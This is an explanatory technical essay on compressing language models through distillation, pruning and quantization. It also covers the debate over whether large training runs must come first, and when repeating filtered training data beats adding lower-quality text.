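A simpler method is to generate answers with the teacher and fine-tune the student on them as ordinary text. The student gets one word at each position instead of the full distribution, but it learns the proportions over many answers, because a word with a 29% probability appears 29% of the time. Developers can use any model as the teacher if they can collect its answers.

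DeepSeek made the best-known demonstration with R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples for two or three epochs, with no reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems with long worked solutions. DeepSeek generated several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks.

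The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
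| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

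The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on both mathematics tests but did clearly worse on science and programming. The result therefore shows that mathematical problem-solving transferred more than general ability did. The 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME and 9 on GPQA Diamond. It needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, but because it is a dense model, it uses only about 14% less compute per token.

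DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach this level without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the batch size as 512 attempts per step, so the run used more than 5 million attempts. The model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. In earlier experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

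Later researchers needed far fewer examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), fine-tuning the same Qwen model on R1's answers to just 920 old AIME problems beat applying reinforcement learning to it directly. The student probably learned to use mathematics it had already learned in long, self-correcting solutions, since such a small set can't contain much new mathematics.

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model sometimes finds by itself, whereas a teacher model can show it solutions it would never have found. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by giving models up to 256 attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With many attempts, reinforcement learning did not enable the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems that its base model couldn't. The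 version distilled from R1 solved considerably more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

DeepSeek found that applying reinforcement learning to its distilled models improved them considerably further, though it did not publish those results. It also concluded that going beyond the current best models may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation brought the smaller models close to R1, but none matched it.

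### On-policy distillation

A student that learns from finished answers only sees the situations its teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and further mistakes follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own writing:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
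3. Each token gets a score, log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student writes "lawnmower" after giving it a probability of 20%, and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. The average score over the student's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary distillation weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for missing anything the teacher might have written. The reverse version weights each word by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. That suits a small student, which can learn one good way to solve a problem without covering all of them.

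Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, while on-policy distillation uses a teacher model to score every token the student model writes. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student gets a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan wrong because it treats the puzzle as pure arithmetic. The teacher assigns low probabilities to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning. It does not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the earlier steps.

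On-policy distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using it for six small models with between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. The models first trained on answers written by larger models, then wrote their own answers, with a 32-billion or 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour on one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. These figures don't include the computing used to train the teacher.

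Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 400,000 written answers and scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more written answers would have taken 9 times as much compute if those answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them. Nobody ran that comparison, and the estimate assumes that the earlier trend continues up to 2 million answers. The company also used an 8-billion-parameter teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, though it counted the larger model's compute. Since the teacher and student were the same size, the experiment shows that the training method is efficient, but it did not move any ability from a large model to a smaller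 one.

The student may not need to keep writing new answers during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student write all its answers before training, ran the teacher over them once, and then trained the student on this fixed set. Across 17 pairs of teachers and students with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, the fixed set gave better results than continually writing new answers in 14 pairs and came within 2.6 points in the other three. Training was also up to 11.4 times faster.

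In one pair, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Before training, the student averaged 9.0% on four sets of competition problems, while the teacher averaged 47.5%. On-policy distillation raised the student's average to 26.2%, and the fixed set raised it to 39.8%, closing about four-fifths of the gap with the teacher.

The best method depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's 64 most likely tokens at every position and measured how many they had in common. The overlap was 62.5% for the pair above. For a pair with an overlap of 89%, both methods reached 74.1%, against 74.4% for the teacher. When the models differ a lot, the student's new answers tend to grow longer during training and less like anything the teacher would write, and the teacher's scores become less useful. It still mattered that the student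 wrote the text, as the results got worse when the researchers replaced its fixed answers with the teacher's.

### Pruning followed by distillation

Distillation usually starts with a separate small network. Pruning makes a small network by removing parts of the large one, so the small network begins with many of the large network's weights.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process it. A list of numbers represents each token as it passes through the stack, and the length of that list is the model's hidden size. Developers can remove whole layers (depth pruning), or remove heads, neurons and entries in the list (width pruning).

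NVIDIA's method, Minitron, works like this:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 text samples and record how strongly each head, neuron and list entry responds.
2. Rank the parts by the strength of their response and cut the weakest. To rank a layer, remove it and measure how much the model's predictions suffer.
3. Retrain the smaller network by distillation on probabilities, with the original model as the teacher.

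The first two steps take very little compute but damage the model, and the third repairs it. Muralidharan and colleagues cut Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, to about 8 billion parameters and briefly retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens, after which its loss was 2.05. A network of similar size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95 after the same training, so the surviving weights had kept much of what the large model had learned.

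*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models from other companies. The table shows how the models in both studies scored on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Original model | Parameters | Share removed | Retraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B | 15.6 → 8.3 billion | 47% | 94 billion | 66.6 → 63.8 | 48.5 → 51.3 |
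| Mistral NeMo 12B | 12.2 → 8.4 billion | 31% | 380 billion | 69.0 → 69.5 | 56.4 → 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, width | 8.0 → 4.5 billion | 44% | 94 billion | 65.3 → 60.5 | 48.6 → 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, depth | 8.0 → 4.5 billion | 44% | 94 billion | 65.3 → 58.7 | 48.6 → 16.8 |

Removing about a third of Mistral NeMo did not lower its scores on these two tests. Removing nearly half of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores considerably, and the size of the drop depended on how NVIDIA removed it. The depth-pruned version, which lost half of the model's 32 layers, ran 2.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned version, but its mathematics score fell by two-thirds. The two versions are less than 2 points apart on MMLU, so a knowledge test alone would have hidden most of the difference. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger criticize earlier comparisons of compression methods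 for relying mainly on knowledge tests.

NVIDIA used 94 billion tokens to make the smaller versions of Llama 3.1 8B, while Meta had trained the original on roughly 160 times as many. The 94 billion excludes about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own data, on which it first trained the original model. NVIDIA did this because it didn't have Meta's training data, and the original model was a poor teacher on unfamiliar text.

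Muralidharan and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model scored 9 points higher on MMLU than Nemotron-3 8B, which NVIDIA had trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens. Nemotron-3 was an older model trained on older data, so pruning explains only part of that gap. NVIDIA has since extended the method to newer designs. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes cutting Nemotron-H, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with another mechanism, from 8 to 4 billion parameters with 380 billion tokens of retraining, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the original.

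### Quantization

Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits. Developers normally use 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes. At 8 bits it takes up 30 gigabytes, and at 4 bits only 15, which fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The real figure is slightly higher if, for example, every group of 32 parameters also needs a 16-bit scale, which brings the model to 4.5 bits per parameter, or about 17 gigabytes.

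To recover the weights, the computer multiplies the small stored numbers by the scale. Four bits can represent 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.30, a scale of about 0.043 covers the range, and a weight of 0.10 is stored as 2 and restored as 0.086, which is a small error. But if the group also contains a weight of 3.0, the scale has to be ten times larger, and 0.10 rounds to zero. Much quantization research is about handling these outliers.

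A quantized model performs as many operations per token as the original, but it usually writes faster, because a chip generating text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) compared models that take up the same amount of memory. A larger model at 4 bits nearly always beat a smaller one at 16 bits, and going down to 3 bits usually made things worse.

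Developers had trained those models on far less text than they use today, and later work found that overtrained models tolerate rounding less well. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and measured how much the loss rose when they quantized the finished models. The increase followed

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

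where P is the number of bits per weight, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. It also grows with the number of training tokens, D, and shrinks with the number of parameters, N. Since a and b are similar, it depends mostly on the number of tokens per parameter, which is what overtraining raises.

A likely reason is that a model trained on more text packs more information into the same number of weights, so the fine detail that rounding removes matters more. Each extra token lowers the unquantized model's loss by less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Past some point, more pretraining makes the quantized model worse even while the original improves. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints.

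This would mean the savings from overtraining and compression can't simply be added together. The pruning results fit that idea, though a comparison of two models from different companies is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B had seen nearly four times as many tokens per parameter as Nemotron-4 15B, and it lost more on MMLU after a similar cut and the same amount of retraining.

The amount of text may not be the real cause, however. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The damage from quantization rose mainly when developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), as they usually do towards the end of training, and largely regardless of how much text the model had been trained on. If they are right,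 developers can avoid some of the damage by choosing better training settings. Their models were also much larger than those of Kumar and colleagues, so their results are a better guide to current practice.

Developers can also include the rounding in training, so that the weights adapt to it. OpenAI did this in post-training for its open gpt-oss models in 2025. Most of the models' weights take up just over 4 bits each, and the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

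### Whether compressed models have a higher capability density

If pruning removes the least useful parts of a network, each remaining parameter should on average contribute more. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Densing Law of LLMs* with a measure called capability density. They estimate how large a model from a reference series would need to be to match a given model's benchmark scores, then divide that size by the given model's actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

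In a comparison of five compressed models with the larger models they came from, only Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a higher density, or performance relative to size, than its original. The other four were Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's pruned Llama 3.1. Their performance had fallen by more than the reduction in size could justify.

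Xiao and colleagues suspect that the small models got too little training after compression. That is plausible for NVIDIA's model, which trained on 94 billion tokens, but it doesn't explain Llama 3.2 3B, which trained on 9 trillion tokens according to a comparison in *Minitron-SSM*. For Llama, the capacity gap might contribute, or 3 billion parameters may be too few to retain the larger model's abilities.

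Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, a model outside their comparison, gives a different result. It has 31% fewer parameters than Mistral NeMo 12B, the model it was compressed from. Sreenivas and colleagues report scores for three of the five benchmarks that the density measure uses, and the compressed model beat the original on all three: 69.5 against 69.0 on MMLU, 36.2 against 23.8 on HumanEval, and 43.8 against 42.6 on MBPP, another programming test. By definition, a model that matches the original's scores with 31% fewer parameters has a density about 45% higher. Some of the gain probably came from NVIDIA's training data, because the 12-billion-parameter model also improved on MMLU and MBPP after training on it. It then scored slightly higher than the compressed model on both. So compression can raise density, at least with a moderate cut and several hundred billion tokens of retraining.

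The density comparison covers only pretrained models, so it doesn't apply to R1's students or on-policy distillation. It is also a stricter test than some developers need. For a developer who needs a model of a certain size, the alternative to a compressed model is one trained from scratch at that size, and the compressed model can be the better choice even if it has a lower density than its original. For example, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B scored 4 points higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size and which Meta trained on about 40 times as many tokens.

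## The view that scale comes first and efficient models follow from it

Distillation, pruning and quantization all start from a large model that is already trained. People who put scale first think that large training runs produce new abilities, and that cheaper ways to get them come later. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes AI development in roughly this order. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge amount of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model can do.

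The argument has four premises:

1. General methods that use more compute tend to overtake methods that people design by hand.
2. Efficiency gains multiply compute, so they don't replace it.
3. Teachers, quality classifiers and synthetic text come from earlier large models.
4. Some of what a large model has learned does not fit in a smaller one.

If all four are true, the most capable models will keep coming from the largest training runs, and small models will match them later. Some of the view's best-known defenders run companies that raise money to buy computers, so they have a commercial interest in it, as DatologyAI does in data curation.

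### General methods and hand-designed ones

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program.

The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that this happens because computation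 keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat the available compute as fixed have to rely on human knowledge, but far more compute becomes available within a few years.

A web filter is partly a hand-designed method, because somebody decided that school-like text is good. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) expect filters to lose out as other hand-designed methods have, at around 10^30 FLOP.

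Sutton's history is weaker evidence against the other efficient methods. Distillation builds in almost no human knowledge about language, and a language model that cleans web pages replaces hand-written rules with computation. Both are general methods that can use more compute, so the essay supports them about as well as it supports larger training runs. Sutton also picked his cases as illustrations and didn't count the ones where human knowledge lasted. He mentions that vision networks kept convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture, though many later systems do without it.

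A hand-designed filter that kept its full advantage while compute grew a thousandfold would be good evidence against the first premise.

### Why efficiency multiplies compute

Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute times the efficiency gain, which is the compute multiplier. For a compute-optimal model, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the formula

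L(C) = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

where C is effective compute. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that better training can remove. Since 10^−0.155 is about 0.70, ten times the effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, whether it comes from a better method or from more chips.

| Developer has | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
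| Neither advantage | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 | 0.204 |
| A better method | 10^24 | 10 | 10^25 | 0.143 |
| More compute | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 | 0.143 |
| Both | 10^25 | 10 | 10^26 | 0.100 |

The exponent of 0.155 is close to what the original Chinchilla fit implies. The corrected fit implies about 0.18, which would make the reduction from each tenfold step 34% instead of 30%.

A developer with a tenfold better method can therefore catch a rival that has ten times the compute. But once the rival adopts the method too, its reducible loss falls to half the starting value and it is ahead again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that leading companies often find efficiency multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and that US companies would soon adopt any DeepSeek methods they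 lacked and use them in much larger training runs. He also expects companies to put all the savings into more capable models. The essay argues for restricting chip exports to China, a policy that makes more sense if compute remains decisive.

The simple multiplication assumes that a multiplier stays the same at every scale. Epoch AI cites a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, in which the transformer's multiplier was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If multipliers grow like this, the developers with the most compute gain the most from a new method. If they shrink, efficiency and compute are partial substitutes. The second premise would be false for a method that produced equally good models at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because the extra compute would add nothing.

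### Where teachers and synthetic text come from

Llama 3 70B graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, GPT-3.5 generated the textbooks used to train phi-1, and R1 generated the solutions that DeepSeek used to train its small models. In each case, developers relied on an existing model that had taken much more compute to train. The share of that compute to count toward each small model depends on how many small models are trained with the larger model's help.

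ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that alone should put the US labs about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for Chinese labs. The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. If the figure is roughly right, distillation halves the gap, but Chinese labs remain behind and depend on continued access to US models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder, although users can still see a coding agent's actions.

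The third premise is not true of every efficient method. Removing duplicates doesn't require a large model. Thinking Machines got slightly better results from a teacher the same size as the student. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei says that its training involved no larger or more expensive model, and that it beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks.

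The clearest counterexample to this view would be a small model that matched the best models of its time without training on any larger model's output. Such a case is getting hard to verify, because ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text generated by large models.

### What might not fit in a small model

In the scaling law, training a model on more text does not reduce the loss that comes from its limited size. This loss most likely reflects missing facts, since the model has to store each fact in its weights. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that larger models also master narrower and rarer abilities.

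Abilities that are rarely needed to predict text barely affect a model's average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and one that can calculate gives it 99%. Their losses on that token are 4.6 and 0.01, but the difference averaged over all tokens is less than 0.005. Two models can therefore have nearly the same loss even if one lacks many abilities that the other has.

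Better data and training methods can raise the limit on what a model of a given size can do, and a small model can look up facts it hasn't stored. The fourth premise would be doubtful if small models matched much larger ones from the same time on obscure facts and long, unfamiliar tasks, in tests written after the models were trained.

### The reply from diminishing returns

The best reply is to accept that efficiency multiplies compute but question how much the resulting lead is worth. In the table above, the better method lowers the loss by 0.061 for the developer with less compute and by 0.043 for the one with more. Each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the last.

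Gundlach and colleagues build their argument on this. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year and from better algorithms that multiply its value by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the frontier developer's 14-fold. With a starting budget of 10^20 FLOP, their formula gives these results:

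| Year | Frontier spending per run | Meek reducible loss | Frontier reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer keeps spending more. By then, that developer has removed most of its reducible loss, so it has little left to gain, while the meek developer is still improving.

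People who only want to run a model may catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times larger each year. Under compute-optimal training, the compute used to train a model grows with the square of its size, so the quality a user can afford rises very quickly until they can run the best model available, which somebody still has to train.

The evidence they collected is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

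### Where the reply could fail

The formula gives every developer the same algorithmic progress, but companies keep some of their methods secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the company had withheld details of what was speeding up its research because they were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If all algorithmic progress stayed private, the meek developer would benefit only from cheaper hardware, and the gap in the formula would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3 years.

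The argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's summary of his post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Two developers could therefore reach similar losses while the one with more compute for reinforcement learning had more capable models. The figures also count against a simple version of the scale-first view, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876) but also a lower score (137).

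Loss at the frontier has not followed the smooth slowdown in the table either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Whether developers with small budgets get the same improvement depends on how much of that research reaches them.

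A small gap in loss may also matter a great deal. OpenAI expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. In the table, the gap shrinks after year 3, but the ratio of the meek developer's reducible loss to the frontier developer's keeps growing and reaches seven by year 10.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three original researchers, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test. If there is no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly.

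The length of task a model can complete has no maximum. If a task takes n independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε, the model has a 50% chance of finishing when n is about 0.69/ε.

| Error per step | Success per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 1,386 |

In both pairs of rows, the better model makes half as many errors. Its lead in success per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, while its lead in task length grows from about 70 steps to about 700. The cheaper model will soon be good enough for someone who checks an agent's work after every step, but not for someone who wants to leave the agent alone for a week. The researchers estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute, while the corrected Chinchilla law gives about 50 times.

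A cheap phone can now beat any human player at chess, so more compute is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps an engine that has to beat other engines.

Fogelson and colleagues warn that even where the gap closes, it may first widen for a long time. They also note that frontier developers can keep increasing their spending exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If customers stopped paying more for better models, the gap in compute could begin to shrink.

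## Does filtering still help when compute is plentiful?

Filtering improves a dataset but also shrinks it. The smaller size doesn't matter when compute is limited, because even a strict filter leaves more text than the training run can use. With plentiful compute, the filtered text runs out, and the developer has to repeat it or add back lower-quality text.

DCLM-Baseline, the filtered dataset from the DCLM project, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or more than five epochs (full passes) over the dataset. Overtrained models, which use more tokens per parameter, need this much data at a much smaller size. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek's V4 model, and at that ratio a model with only 33 billion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens.

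DCLM-Baseline also contains less distinct text than its size suggests, because its builders removed duplicates only within separate portions of the data. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-copies made up 33% of a version built from a small part of the web and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web archive files. If the full dataset is about as repetitive as the larger version, training for five epochs would use each distinct document about 30 times on average.

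The total supply of text is limited too. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens. The DCLM pool, which covers Common Crawl up to 2023, has 240 trillion. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, cites annual growth of about 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute. Compute-optimal training needs twice as many tokens when compute quadruples. At these rates, a developer who needs 3.8 trillion tokens this year would need about as many as the whole DCLM pool holds six years from now.

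### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that a token loses a fixed share of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. The training text is then worth

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

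fresh tokens, where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one) and R\* is a constant, which they fitted at about 15.

| Epochs | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion distinct tokens once. Under this scaling law, training on 20 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline would be equivalent to training on about 18 trillion fresh ones, so the trillion-parameter model would lose little from the repetition.

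The researchers also found that a developer could replace up to half the text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then repeating it four times would provide eight times as much training data. They recommended filtering mainly for noisy datasets, but they ran most of their experiments on C4, which is already fairly clean.

A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises again. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their law leaves out this effect, called overfitting, so in their formula more repetition never does harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for it. The model still learns something from repeated tokens, but the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

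The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They compared each run with one pass over the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. Repetition raised the loss, in bits per byte, by about

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × N/U

Doubling the number of parameters (N) roughly doubles the penalty for each repeat of the same text. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion parameters.

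A second epoch was worth nearly as much as fresh text in every case. The average value of all repeated tokens dropped to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. This is about 5 or 6 epochs at the Chinchilla ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 epochs at 300, so repeated data stays useful for more epochs when a model is overtrained.

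The trillion-parameter model needs five epochs, which is almost exactly its half-value point. Its 16 trillion repeated tokens would be worth about 8 trillion fresh ones under the newer law and 14 trillion under the older one. Both figures are long extrapolations, but the newer law models the damage from repetition better. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the older law.

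The loss was also up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when the model trained on one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next than when the same repeats were spread over the whole run.

### Repeating good text or adding worse text

If repeated text keeps losing value, a mediocre page the model has never seen eventually becomes more useful than an excellent one it has seen ten times. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured where this happens for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%.

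With training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times. The best share of the data to keep rose with the length of training: 10% for up to 100 million examples, 20% for up to 350 million, and 30% after that. According to fitted curves, the top tenth of the data became less useful than the fourth tenth after about four epochs.

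These numbers don't carry over to language models. A CLIP model learns by comparing each image-text pair with many others, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset. Goyal and colleagues note that a larger pool might therefore tolerate far more repetition. Their general point, that choosing a filter's threshold requires knowing the compute budget, applies to any type of model.

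Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They used DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, which is filtered only by simple rules, and DCLM-Baseline, which is the top 10% of that dataset. They trained models for the same number of tokens, either on one pass over RefinedWeb text or on several passes over a smaller amount of DCLM-Baseline text. The table shows the average score of a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks after training on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. Weight decay shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every training step, which makes memorising harder.

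| Epochs | Distinct tokens | Score, usual weight decay | Score, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 |

With the best weight decay, ten epochs of the filtered text still beat one pass over RefinedWeb across compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. The test was demanding because the model trained for ten epochs had only 2 distinct tokens per parameter, while the trillion-parameter model would have 3.8.

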